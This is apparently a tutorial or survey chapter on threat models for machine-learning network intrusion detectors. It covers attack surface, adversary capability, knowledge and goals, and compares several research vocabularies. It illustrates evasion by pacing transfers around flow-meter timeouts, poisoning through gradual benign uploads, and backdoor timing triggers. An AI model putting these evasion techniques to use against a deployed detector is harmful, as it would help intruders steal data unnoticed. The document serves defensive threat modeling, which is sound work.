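# Adversary capability and attack surface in machine learning threat models

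## Threat models and learning-based intrusion detection

In computer security, a threat model describes the adversary a system has to withstand, including where the adversary can attack, what they know and can do, and what they want to achieve. Engineers wrote threat models long before machine learning, but systems that learn from data need them for an extra reason, because people can attack such systems through their data alone, without breaking into any computer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes as exploiting the "statistical, data-based nature" of the systems.

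A network intrusion detector examines traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Older detectors rely on rules that experts write by hand. These rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to detectors that learn from recorded traffic. Intrusion detection is a good example for threat modeling because real attackers try to fool the detector. In *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security*, Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues (2019) call such applications adversarial in nature because adversaries constantly probe them with inputs designed to get past them.

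### From packets to an alert

Suppose an intruder has taken over an office laptop and is copying files from it to an outside server. The laptop sends the files as packets, small units with a header (addresses, port numbers, protocol, flags) and a payload. A sensor on the network copies and timestamps each packet as it passes. A common tool for this is tcpdump, and the literature calls the recording a TCP dump. The intruder has encrypted the connection, so nobody can read the files from the recording.

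Learned detectors usually work on summaries of packets. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, describe how a flow meter makes these summaries. It groups packets that share five values (source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol) into one record, called a flow. For each new packet, the meter looks up the five values in a table and updates the counters of the matching record or opens a new record. The record closes when the two computers signal the end of the connection, when no packet has arrived for a set time (typically 15 to 30 seconds on a busy network), or when the flow reaches a maximum duration (typically 5 to 30 minutes). Summarizing packets this way can shrink the data by orders of magnitude. It also works on encrypted traffic, because packet sizes and times stay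 visible.

Suppose the copying takes 40 seconds and produces 10,000 packets totaling 12 million bytes. From the flow record, the detector computes features, the numbers that the model will receive: 1,200 bytes per packet, 250 packets per second, the ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes, and the spread of the gaps between packets. The number of features varies between detectors. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026), which presents a system for detecting and blocking attacks, uses three: duration, number of packets and number of bytes. The detector in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses thirty. The design of *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), an open-source detector for organizations with few resources, calls for forty, but the software computes 28 and fills the other twelve with a placeholder. However many features a detector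 uses, the model receives only their values and no direct information about the laptop or the files.

The model turns that row into a score, such as a 0.93 probability that the flow is an attack. If the operators have set the alarm threshold at 0.9, the detector raises an alert. The response to an alert depends on the installation. *BARS* (2026), a proposal for reducing false alarms, treats as standard a pipeline in which alerts go to a security operations center, where analysts sort through them. *ML Defender* has a component that writes firewall rules automatically once the software has confirmed a detection. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls a system that identifies intrusions an intrusion detection system, and one that also acts to stop them an intrusion prevention system.

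### Training, inference and retraining

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write a model of this kind as a function $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the row of features and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine how features combine into a score. In a very crude detector with three features, $\theta$ might be three weights and a constant.

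During training, a learning algorithm uses past flows to find good values of $\theta$. It adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. Developers then test the model on flows held out of training. Once satisfied with the results, they fix $\theta$ and run the model on new traffic, a stage called inference or deployment.

Supervised classification is awkward to train because someone has to label every flow in the training data as benign or attack. One way to get reliable labels is to generate the traffic in a laboratory. But laboratory traffic is much less varied than real traffic, and Pekár and colleagues warn that models trained only on it often do significantly worse in production. Anomaly detection doesn't need labels. The algorithm can learn a pattern of normal activity from plain TCP dumps of a network's everyday traffic,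 and the detector then flags whatever departs from that pattern.

Each approach fails in its own way. Ibitoye and colleagues summarize a comparison by Laskov and others, in which the best supervised method, a decision tree, caught 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, so long as the attacks were of kinds present in the training data. On new kinds of attack the accuracy of the supervised methods dropped significantly. The unsupervised methods did about as well on new attacks as on familiar ones, and on the new ones they beat the supervised methods. (A false positive rate of 1% is also worse than it sounds. On a network with a million benign flows a day it produces 10,000 false alerts. If a hundred of the day's flows are hostile and the detector catches 95, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.)

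Normal network traffic also changes over time as new users, services and applications arrive. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data, and this assumption becomes less accurate the longer a model is used on a live network. Operators therefore retrain the model periodically on recent traffic, and some detectors update their parameters continuously, which is called online learning. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that anyone who can send traffic while the operators are collecting data can influence the next model.

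An intruder can thus make the detector fail in two main ways. Evasion means altering an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. For example, the intruder might slow the copying down until the score falls below 0.9. Poisoning means altering the training data or the training process so that the resulting model is faulty. The intruder might send large, harmless uploads for some weeks so that the model learns to treat large uploads as normal when it is next retrained. This works only if the retraining happens before the theft.

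*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) reserves "attack" for what targets the learning system and uses "intrusion" for what targets the computers it protects. By these definitions, stealing files is an intrusion, and slowing the theft to fool the detector is an attack. Many researchers use "attack" for both, and usually only the context shows which they mean.

### Secure against whom?

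Whether the detector in the example is secure depends on what the intruder knows and can do. It catches an intruder who has never heard of it and copies the files at full speed. An intruder with a copy of the model can compute the score of any plan in advance, test slower and slower transfers, and carry out the first one that scores below 0.9. The detector's parameters and its accuracy on test data are the same in both cases.

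At the far end, no detector is secure. Papernot and colleagues, in the version of *SoK* that they published in 2018, observe that an adversary with unlimited power over the training data can make the learner learn any function whatever. They also report a worst-case theorem by Kearns and colleagues that puts a number on the limit. Let $\beta$ be the fraction of the training data that the adversary can modify, and $\varepsilon$ the error rate that the defender is willing to accept at inference. Then, for any learning algorithm, the defender can reach the target only if

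$$\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Therefore, without assumptions about the traffic, no vendor can guarantee 90% accuracy under poisoning unless the adversary controls less than that share of the training data.

The defender writes such conditions down in a threat model. Papernot and colleagues build theirs from the attack surface, the adversary's capability and the adversary's goal. The attack surface comprises all the points at which an adversary could enter data into the system, extract data from it or alter it. The detector's attack surface runs from the sensor to the firewall rule and includes the collection of training data. Capability is what a particular adversary knows and can do. For example, an insider may be able to read the model, while an eavesdropper has only TCP dumps. In 2010, Barreno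 and colleagues had used "threat model" more narrowly, for a profile of the attackers' motivation and capabilities, so theirs does not include the attack surface.

### What the adversary wants

For goals, Papernot and colleagues start from a triad that computer security has used for decades: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The intruder with the laptop is attacking the system's integrity, which means trying to make it produce outputs that suit the adversary. Here, the desired output is no alarm. If the detector raises an alarm only above a threshold, a small drop in the score, such as from 0.93 to 0.89, can be enough to cross it, even if the model does not rate the copying as harmless.

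An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting a service. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues raised the possibility that an adversary could provoke so many false alarms that administrators switch the detector off. Their later paper gives the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants customers' visits to a competitor's web store blocked as intrusions. The harm depends on where the alerts go. A false alarm sent to analysts takes up their time, but one sent straight to a firewall cuts off the connection, so the adversary can use the detector itself to deny service.

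Confidentiality concerns the model and its data. An intrusion detector's training set records which machines in an organization communicated with which others, and when, so the data is valuable to an adversary in itself. An adversary who steals the model's parameters can use them to plan an evasion without time pressure. Papernot and colleagues add privacy as a fourth goal, for cases where the attack harms the people the data describe. NIST uses "privacy" for both confidentiality and privacy, but notes that "confidentiality" is more common in traditional cybersecurity.

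Researchers draw the line between integrity and availability attacks differently. Barreno and colleagues define integrity attacks as working through false negatives (intrusions that the detector lets pass) and availability attacks as usually working through false positives. Papernot and colleagues count any output of the adversary's choosing as a breach of integrity. A merchant who gets a rival's customers blocked is therefore attacking availability under the first definition and arguably both integrity and availability under the second. The label probably matters little, provided that whoever writes the threat model states which errors the adversary is trying to cause.

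### Where the framework came from

Most of this vocabulary goes back to a group at the University of California, Berkeley. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, which also used an intrusion detector as its running example, sorted attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory ones, which only probe or analyze the finished learner. Security violation separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on a particular data point to indiscriminate ones that seek any error. The 2010 paper crossed the three axes to get eight classes of attack and modeled them as a game in which the defender chooses a learning procedure, the attacker chooses data, and each has a cost for every mistake the classifier makes. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy to the list of violations and examined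 in more detail what limits an adversary's knowledge and power in practice. All these versions describe capability by the influence axis, which records only whether the adversary can influence the training data.

Papernot, McDaniel, Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman circulated their survey in 2016 and published a revised version at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018. They adopted much of the Berkeley vocabulary, but claimed novelty for considering the entire data pipeline, with the learning algorithm as one component. This was a real change from 2006, when Barreno and colleagues expressly set aside the machinery that translates network events into data points for the learner. In the example, that machinery is the sensor, the flow meter and the computation of features.

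A flow meter closes a record when the connection has been silent for long enough. Pekár and colleagues discuss the resulting split records as a nuisance for measurement, but an intruder can also split records on purpose. If the limit is 30 seconds, the intruder can copy for two seconds, wait for 31, and repeat this for about ten and a half minutes. The same files go out, but the model receives twenty flows of 600,000 bytes each instead of one of 12 million. Within each burst, the bytes per packet and packets per second are unchanged, so a model that relies on those two features might still catch the theft. For a model that has only duration, packets and bytes, every input is a twentieth of what it was. On the Berkeley axes, this is an exploratory integrity attack, like any other evasion. The pipeline view also shows that the intruder has exploited the flow meter, one step before the features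 and two before the model.

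## How capability is told apart from attack surface

An intruder who splits flow records on purpose needs the flow meter to close a record after 30 seconds of silence, and must know about that limit and be able to pace the copying around it. The flow meter is part of the attack surface because it is in the pipeline whether or not anyone exploits it. The knowledge and the control over timing belong to the intruder, so they are part of a capability. Other cases are harder to classify. Machine learning researchers took the term "attack surface" from software security, where it already had more than one definition, and they use "capability" in several ways.

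### Attack surface in software security

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of an attack surface informally for the Windows operating system. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) advised people to install only the product features they need, so that less code is open to future attack. This helps because no vendor can find every error in a large program, and attackers can't exploit errors in a feature that isn't installed.

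Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, turned the idea into a measurement. They describe a surface along three dimensions. Targets and enablers are the processes and data that an attacker wants to control or uses along the way. Channels and protocols are the means of reaching them, such as network sockets. Access rights state who may do what to each process or piece of data. To compare versions of Windows, they list 20 types of feature that attackers are likely to use, give each instance a weight $\omega$, and add up the weights:

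$$\text{surface} = \sum_{\tau} \sum_{i} \omega(\tau_i),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the types of feature and $i$ over the instances of each type. A background service, for example, counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service with both properties therefore contributes 2.1, about five times as much as a service with neither. By this measure the default installation of Windows Server 2003 was much more secure than earlier versions. Turning on the web server raised its score only slightly, whereas on Windows NT 4.0 the same step raised the score dramatically.

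The attack surfaces of two versions of a system can be compared only if the adversary stays the same. Howard and colleagues therefore assume that both versions face the same threat model and ask which one exposes more to attack.

When Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing tried the approach on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose the features or weights, since both had come from Howard's expert knowledge of Windows, and they ended up giving all fourteen Linux features the same weight. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) therefore starts from the movement of data. It defines the attack surface as the ways an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. The surface consists of the methods (functions in the program's code), channels (such as sockets) and data items (such as files) that an attacker can use. A method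 that receives data from outside is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. Each of these resources contributes according to the ratio of the damage an attacker could do with it to the effort required. A method that runs with full administrator privilege counts for more than one that runs as an ordinary user, because attackers are more likely to use it.

Manadhata and Wing say that a larger attack surface means an attacker can probably exploit whatever bugs exist with less effort and do more damage. They treat code quality as a separate matter, so a large surface in this sense does not imply many bugs.

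NIST's glossary of computer security terms defines attack surface more simply, without weights, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A similar definition suits a learned detector, since nobody has agreed on how to weight those points for one. Extraction matters more for a detector than it did for Windows, because an attacker needs only a copy of the parameters to plan an evasion.

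### The detector's surface, point by point

In a diagram in their 2018 version, Papernot and colleagues draw an intrusion detector's surface as its pipeline, from the traffic on the network to the response to an alert. Training adds further points. For the detector in the running example, the list looks roughly like this:

| Point | What some adversary could learn there | What some adversary could change there |
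|---|---|---|
| Monitored network | Sizes, times and headers of packets | The traffic, by sending packets |
| Sensor | Which links it copies | Its filter, so that it skips some packets |
| Stored TCP dump | Recorded traffic | The recording, by deleting or editing packets |
| Flow meter | The timeouts | The timeouts, or the records, by pausing a transfer |
| Feature computation | The list of features and their formulas | The code |
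| Model file | The parameters $\theta$ | The parameters |
| Scoring interface | The score of any flow submitted | The feature rows that reach the model |
| Alarm threshold | The value 0.9 | The value |
| Alerts and firewall rules | Whether a given flow raised an alarm | The alerts or the rules |
| Training data and labels | Past flows, and what analysts called them | Flows or labels |
| Training code | The learning algorithm | The algorithm, or a library it uses |

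No single adversary is likely to reach all eleven points. Someone in the street outside the office may reach none of them, while the person who maintains the server may reach nearly all.

The points of attack are also connected. When operators retrain on recent traffic, anyone who can send packets can also reach the training data. Papernot and colleagues note that the attack surface for poisoning is often worse when a system learns online. The defender's decision to design the system this way enlarges the surface without giving the adversary any more skill or inside knowledge.

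### A point and a means

An attack vector is a point on the attack surface together with a means of exploiting it. Howard used the term for the point alone, applying it to features such as open sockets and enabled guest accounts, which he called likely opportunities of attack. Counting these features was enough to compare versions of Windows, but it doesn't adequately describe adversaries, because two people can reach the same point and only one of them may know how to exploit it.

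A flaw described in a February 2002 Microsoft security bulletin shows why the route needs its own name. The Windows component that displayed web pages did not check the length of an embedded object, so an object of more than 512 bytes could overrun the memory set aside for it and run the attacker's code. Howard and colleagues describe two attacks on this flaw. In the first, the victim visits the attacker's website and the browser passes the page to the faulty component. In the second, the attacker sends the page as an email and the mail program passes it on. The flaw, target and goal are the same in both attacks, but an adversary who can send the victim email and can't lure anyone to a website has only the second vector.

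One vector uses well-timed pauses against the detector's flow meter. The attacker needs patience and knowledge of the meter's timeout. Another vector might flood the meter with tiny connections, filling its table of open records so that it drops or closes some of them early. This takes a lot of traffic and probably attracts attention.

Neither vector needs a programming error. In the software literature, by contrast, Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability as a difference between what a system does and what its designers intended, and require every attack to involve one. A flow meter that closes a record after 30 seconds of inactivity is doing what its designers intended, and so is a model that computes $h_\theta(x)$ correctly and arrives at 0.89. If we say that the designers intended the detector to catch all intrusions, then every missed intrusion is a vulnerability, and the term no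 longer identifies anything an engineer could fix. For learned systems, it seems better to count anything that works as a means of attack.

### The insider and the eavesdropper

Papernot and colleagues introduce capability in their 2016 version as "the whats and hows of the available attacks", and add that it indicates which attack vectors an adversary may use on the surface. Their illustration is the intrusion detector. An internal adversary may have access to the model that distinguishes attacks from normal behavior, whereas a weaker, eavesdropping adversary would have access only to TCP dumps of the traffic. They say that the attack surface is the same in both cases, but that the insider has much more information and is therefore a strictly "stronger" adversary. (Whether "strictly" is justified depends on what else the insider can see.)

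In the 2018 version, capability "defines" the possible attack vectors, where in 2016 it only indicated them. The surface is now "constant", and "stronger" has lost its quotation marks. The first change matters most for the definition, because under the earlier wording capability could have been just a rough guide to the vectors. If capability defines the vectors, the defender can work out from a description of the adversary which ones are open, and two adversaries with the same capability have the same vectors.

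Both versions are awkward in that they distinguish the two adversaries by what they have "access" to but draw a conclusion about how much "information" they have. This step is easy here because someone who can read a model file learns what is in it. But an adversary can have access to a thing without knowledge of it, or knowledge without access, and other papers separate the two.

### Is the surface really the same?

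An insider can open the model file, but an eavesdropper can't. If the attack surface is the set of places where an adversary can attack, the insider appears to have a larger one, which seems to contradict the claim that the surface is constant across adversaries.

Some of the literature supports this objection. In Manadhata and Wing's formal model, entry points exist only relative to an environment, which consists of a user (the adversary), a data store and other systems. A method can be an entry point because the user can pass data to it, so the system may have fewer entry points if the user can do less. Papernot and colleagues sometimes treat the attack surface as dependent on capability too. In discussing poisoning in the 2016 version, they say that the surface is limited if adversaries can modify only the labels of the training data. To be consistent with their own intrusion example,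 they should have said that the capability is limited and the surface is unchanged.

The reply is that "surface" covers every point that any adversary could reach. Let $A$ be the set of adversaries under consideration and $R(a)$ the points that adversary $a$ can reach. Then the surface is the union

$$S = \bigcup_{a \in A} R(a).$$

The model file is in $S$ because the insider can reach it, and it stays in $S$ when the defender considers the eavesdropper instead. The attack surface is $R(a)$ in the objection and $S$ in the reply. Both definitions are coherent, so we have to choose between them by comparing the problems each one causes.

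If the defender uses $R(a)$ as the attack surface, the detector has no surface until someone specifies an adversary, and the defender can shrink the surface by assuming a weaker adversary. A company that considers only eavesdroppers would leave the model file out of the surface. It might then put the file on a shared drive, where an eavesdropper could get it and become a more capable adversary. Comparing two detectors also becomes harder, because a difference between their surfaces could come from the designs or from the assumed adversaries. Access also appears twice in the threat model, in both the surface and the capability.

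The union has different problems. The first is that it makes the claim about the insider and the eavesdropper true by definition, because any two members of $A$ face the same surface, whatever they can do. Papernot and colleagues are therefore stating a convention rather than a finding about intrusion detectors, which seems acceptable because the example is there to explain a term.

A more practical problem is deciding whom to include in $A$. If it includes every conceivable adversary, then the power supply, the engineers' home computers and the factory that made the sensor all belong to the surface, and the list is useless. The 2018 version of the survey divides the people around a deployed system into data owners, system providers, consumers and outsiders, and calls the defender's assumptions about how far to trust each group a trust model. (The outsiders include adversaries who work within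 the enterprise.) Although the survey uses the trust model for another purpose, the defender could use it to limit $A$ to everyone who is not fully trusted. If the company fully trusts the vendor that trains the machine learning model, the points that only the vendor can reach are no longer part of the surface. The surface then depends on a stated assumption about people in general, but still not on which adversary the defender is considering.

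Taking the union can also hide real improvements. Suppose 200 employees can read the model file, and an administrator cuts the number to three. The detector is safer, but $S$ has not changed, because three people can still reach the file and it therefore remains on the surface. Howard and colleagues would count this as a smaller surface, because access rights are one of their dimensions and more generous rights make the surface larger.

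Howard and colleagues differ from Papernot and colleagues mostly in what they write down. Howard and colleagues represent access rights as a set of triples, each consisting of a principal (a user or process), a resource and a right. One triple might be (detection engineer, model file, read), and another (sales employee, scoring interface, query). An adversary who can act as the engineer gets the engineer's rights. The set describes the system, so it stays the same when the defender considers the eavesdropper instead of the insider. It does change when the administrator takes away 197 people's rights, which makes the improvement visible. Listing the surface as points is therefore compatible with recording who may do what at each point, and capability determines which of those points and rights an adversary can use.

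Some later papers use "surface" in a sense that fits neither definition. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) restates the model of Papernot and colleagues but describes the attack surface as the point where the attack takes place, which makes each stage of the pipeline a separate surface. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) moves the insider example to a self-driving car and gives the surface as "the testing time", a stage in the model's life. The insider knows the architecture of the car's vision model, while the weaker adversary has only the images fed to it. The paper assigns both the same surface because both attack after training.

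An attack that involves two places has no clear single point of attack. For example, an insider who wants to evade the detector reads the parameters at the model file, works out a suitable transfer speed, and then sends packets across the monitored network. With a list of points, we can simply say that the insider reads at the model file and writes at the network.

### Vector and privilege in vulnerability scores

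Ordinary security practice already separates an attacker's route from the rights the attacker needs. Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the incident response association FIRST published in 2023, rates the severity of software flaws on several metrics. Its Attack Vector metric records how remote the attacker can be: anywhere on a wider network, on an adjacent network, on the machine itself, or physically present. Its Privileges Required metric records the level of rights the attacker must already hold, which can be none, low or high.

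Suppose a flaw in the model server lets people download the model file over the internet. Its route is rated "network" regardless of who can use it. The rights it requires are rated "none" if the download works without a login, "low" if it takes an ordinary employee's account, and "high" if only an administrator can trigger it. The flaw is more severe the fewer rights it requires.

CVSS is only a partial parallel to machine learning threat models. It rates flaws, not adversaries, and its "attack vector" specifies a broad class of location but no means. Assessors are also told to assume that the attacker knows the target system well. That is a sensible precaution for a conventional flaw, but it removes what distinguishes the insider from the eavesdropper in the example, which is knowledge of the model.

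### What "capability" covers

Papernot and colleagues count both the adversary's possible actions and the adversary's information as capability. Others define capability differently, so readers comparing papers can easily mistake a difference in terminology for a difference between adversaries.

Chakraborty and colleagues define capability as the amount of information an adversary has about the system, but the training-phase capabilities they list are all actions: injecting new data, modifying existing data and tampering with the learning algorithm. An adversary who knows nothing about the model but can add a thousand records to the training set has almost no capability by their definition and considerable capability by their list.

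Huang and colleagues instead define capability as control over data, which covers whether the adversary can influence training, which data points the adversary can alter, and how far. They treat knowledge of the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data as a separate part of the model. They also distinguish adversaries by the class of data they can affect. An attacker outside the system can usually create only malicious data, whereas an insider might also be able to alter benign data, a possibility the paper leaves to future work. Their insider can therefore change more than an outsider can, while the insider of Papernot and colleagues can see more.

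The most detailed list is in NIST's taxonomy. For systems that make predictions, such as the detector, it names six capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying training samples. Anyone whose traffic ends up in the training set has some of this.
- Model control: changing the parameters, for example by editing the model file.
- Testing data control: altering the inputs that the deployed model judges, as the intruder does by slowing the transfer.
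- Label limit: a restriction on control over the labels of training samples. An intruder may be able to plant flows in the training set while analysts decide what to call them.
- Source code control: modifying the learning algorithm's code, including any open-source libraries it uses.
- Query access: submitting inputs to the model and receiving its predictions.

Unlike the others, the fourth item describes something the attacker lacks. NIST includes it because some poisoning attacks work without control over labels, and a threat model must have a way to specify this.

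NIST then connects each type of attack to the capabilities it requires. A backdoor attack usually requires both training data control, to plant a pattern in the training data, and testing data control, to put the same pattern in a later input and trigger the misclassification. Against the detector, the adversary might send harmless uploads with a peculiar rhythm of pauses until the model learns to treat that rhythm as normal, and then copy the stolen files with the same rhythm. Source code control is another way to plant the backdoor, particularly if the company has outsourced the training.

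In this taxonomy, knowledge is separate from capability, so reading the parameters is not a capability. NIST warns, however, that being able to see the data, code or parameters may be crucial for stronger attacks, even if the attacker can't modify them.

To compare the vocabularies, suppose the intruder with the laptop has also stolen a detection engineer's password. The password lets the intruder read the model file, which contains the architecture, the parameters and the list of features. The intruder cannot change the file or see the training data. The intruder can send any traffic from the laptop and has until morning, and the operators will not retrain the model before then.

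| Vocabulary | What "capability" covers | This intruder's capability | What goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Actions and information | Can read the model and shape the traffic it judges; a white-box adversary | Goal and attack surface |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Information, by their definition | Knows the architecture and parameters | Sending altered traffic, which they treat as an evasion scenario under the attack surface |
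| Huang and colleagues | Control over data | Can shape malicious traffic at inference, but not training data or other people's traffic | Knowledge of the features and the model, without the training data |
| NIST | Six kinds of control or access | Testing data control | Knowledge: gray-box, because the training data is missing |

The same person appears in the table as a white-box adversary in one row and a gray-box adversary in another, because Papernot and colleagues require only some information about the model or its training data for "white-box", while NIST requires full knowledge. Huang and colleagues suppose that an adversary who knows the algorithm, the features and the data can reconstruct the classifier. An adversary who steals the finished parameters doesn't need to reconstruct it, but knowledge of those parameters doesn't clearly fit any of the three components.

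In the original example, taken literally, the insider only reads the model and the eavesdropper only reads TCP dumps. Neither changes any data, parameters or code, and neither submits queries, so by NIST's list neither has any capabilities and they differ only in knowledge. The same holds in the vocabulary of Huang and colleagues. The claim that the insider has the greater capability is therefore true as Papernot and colleagues use the term and false as NIST uses it, although they don't disagree about what either adversary can see or do.

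The broad definition has some merit. The vectors open to an adversary depend on both actions and information, so if capability is to define the vectors, as it does in the 2018 version, it must include both. The drawback is that "more capable" can then mean either able to do more or better informed, which are unrelated. Papernot and colleagues seem to have needed the distinction themselves, since the table of known attacks in their 2016 version has separate columns for knowledge of the model, access to its inputs and outputs, and access to training data.

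### Writing an adversary as a triple

One can keep the broad definition and still see its parts by writing a capability as a triple,

$$a = (I, O, B).$$

The notation is only a convenience, and none of the works above uses it. $I$ is the information the adversary has about the model, its features, its training data and its defenses. $O$ is the set of operations the adversary is able to perform, each paired with a point on the surface. The operations are reading, querying and writing, so

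$$O \subseteq \{\text{read}, \text{query}, \text{write}\} \times S.$$

(These operations could naturally be called "permitted" in the sense that the system lets them happen, although the company did not give the intruder permission to use the engineer's password.) $B$ is the budget, which limits how much the adversary can do. The triple does not include the adversary's goal, since two people with identical capabilities may want different things.

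For the intruder with the stolen password, $I$ contains $\theta$ and the list of features, $O$ contains (read, model file) and (write, monitored network), and $B$ is one night. For the eavesdropper, $I$ contains whatever the recorded traffic reveals, $O$ contains only (read, stored TCP dump), and $B$ might be a month of recordings. A vector is open to an adversary if its means requires only information in $I$ and operations in $O$, and stays within $B$. The intruder can use the stolen parameters to choose in advance a transfer speed that scores below 0.9, and that speed and the monitored network together form a vector open to the intruder. The eavesdropper has no write operation and so can't evade anything, however much the recordings reveal.

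Different defenses change different parts of this description. If the operators remove the scoring interface, they remove a point from $S$, and every adversary who could query it loses that operation. If they cancel the engineer's password, they remove (read, model file) from one adversary's $O$ but do not change $S$. A cap on queries per day reduces $B$.

A budget can take more than one form, as Huang and colleagues show with two models of how an adversary corrupts data. In the insertion model, the adversary can make a small number of data points say anything at all. This suits a spam filter, since a spammer can write whatever messages he likes but can get only so many of them into the training set. In the alteration model, the adversary can change any or all of the data points, but only by a limited total amount. This suits a detector that measures traffic volumes over successive windows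 of time, because other people's traffic is in every window and the adversary can only add to it or take some away. If $\delta_i$ is the change to data point $i$, the two budgets are

$$\#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\} \le k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i |\delta_i| \le c.$$

An adversary's budget can limit either how many points the adversary touches or the total change it makes. A limit on the number of points does not convert into a limit on total change, so a threat model has to specify which one it uses. "The adversary controls 1% of the training data" could describe one altered flow in every hundred, or an extra 1% of traffic spread over all the flows.

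An intruder who reads the model file on the attack surface adds $\theta$ to $I$, but $I$ and $O$ still describe different advantages. Suppose an engineer leaves the company with a copy of the model. On the first day, the former engineer knows exactly as much as a colleague who stayed, although (read, model file) is no longer in the former engineer's $O$. Then the operators retrain the detector on the past month's traffic. The colleague can read the new parameters from the new file, while the former engineer has the parameters of a detector that no longer runs and has to guess how different the new one is.

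## What the adversary knows

An engineer who left with a copy of a detector still has useful knowledge after the detector is retrained. The features and the learning algorithm are probably the same, and knowing either would help someone imitate the new model. So an adversary can know some things about a detector but not others, and some of that knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest.

### Five things an adversary might know

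For the detector in the running example, the useful information falls under five headings:

- Training data: the past flows the model learned from, with their labels if it needed any.
- Feature set: which numbers the model receives, and how the software computes them from packets.
- Learning algorithm: the kind of model, the loss, and settings such as the number of layers in a neural network, which developers call hyperparameters.
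- Parameters: the values in $\theta$.
- Defenses: anything the operators have added to make attacks harder, such as a filter for suspicious training data.

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli use the first four in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of ten years of adversarial machine learning. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) divide some of them further, separating knowledge of the algorithm from knowledge of its hyperparameters, and knowledge of the raw data from knowledge of the training data that the developers made from it. The last distinction matters for the eavesdropper, who has only TCP dumps and needs the flow meter's timeout and the feature formulas to turn them into training data. If the eavesdropper guesses that the timeout is 60 seconds when it is really 30, a transfer with a 40-second pause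 becomes one flow in the eavesdropper's copy and two in the detector's.

The parts also depend on one another. The parameters are nearly useless to someone who doesn't know which feature each weight belongs to. An attacker with the data, the features and the algorithm can reconstruct the parameters, as Huang and colleagues suppose, but only approximately, because training often involves chance. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues gave a simulated attacker complete knowledge of an image classifier. The attacks worked 78% of the time on the attacker's own copy and 74% on the victim's. The researchers traced the gap to the training software, which processed the examples in a different order on each run, producing slightly different parameters.

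Knowledge of the defenses is easy to leave out of a threat model. Suppose the operators have added a program that rejoins flows split by long silences. An intruder who has $\theta$ but doesn't know about the program will split the transfer into short bursts, and the detector will catch it. NIST counts knowledge of the defenses as part of full knowledge, and notes that researchers have a history of publishing defenses tested against weak adversaries, which stronger attacks then broke. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) criticizes machine learning papers for calling an adversary "adaptive" merely for being aware of the defenses. Security researchers assume that awareness by default, so the paper instead labels an adversary who lacks it "naïve".

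Suciu and colleagues give an example of how knowing the defense helps an attacker. A defense called Reject on Negative Impact examines training examples one at a time and discards any that noticeably worsen the model. An attacker who knows this can spread the damage over many examples, each of which does little harm. On a malware detector, the defense finished running for 97 successful attacks of this kind and reversed none of them.

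### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four components: the training data $\mathcal{D}$, the feature set $\mathcal{X}$, the learning algorithm $f$ (with the function it minimizes) and the trained parameters $w$. They call the whole list $\theta$, but that symbol already stands for the detector's parameters, so the lines below use $K$. A hat over a component means the attacker has only an estimate of it or a substitute for it.

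$$
\begin{aligned}
K_{\text{perfect}} &= (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)\\
K_{\text{limited, surrogate data}} &= (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})\\
K_{\text{limited, surrogate learner}} &= (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})\\
K_{\text{zero}} &= (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})
\end{aligned}
$$

An attacker with perfect knowledge can compute the score of any flow. Defenders test against this attacker to get an upper bound on the damage.

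In the second line, the attacker knows the features and the kind of model but not the training data or the parameters. The attacker collects similar data $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, for instance traffic from another office of the same company, and trains a model on it to get $\hat{w}$. In the third line, the attacker also has to guess the kind of model. This line also covers attackers who know the kind of model but find it too hard to optimize against, and so use an easier one instead.

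The last line is odd because the attacker has "zero" knowledge, yet no component is missing. *Wild Patterns* explains that an attacker always knows something. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it looks for malware, and can infer what sort of files its developers trained it on. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes affect the features. Some detectors classify a program by what it does when it runs, so adding code that never runs doesn't affect them. Similarly, disguising the contents of stolen files would not change the score from a detector that uses only packet sizes and times.

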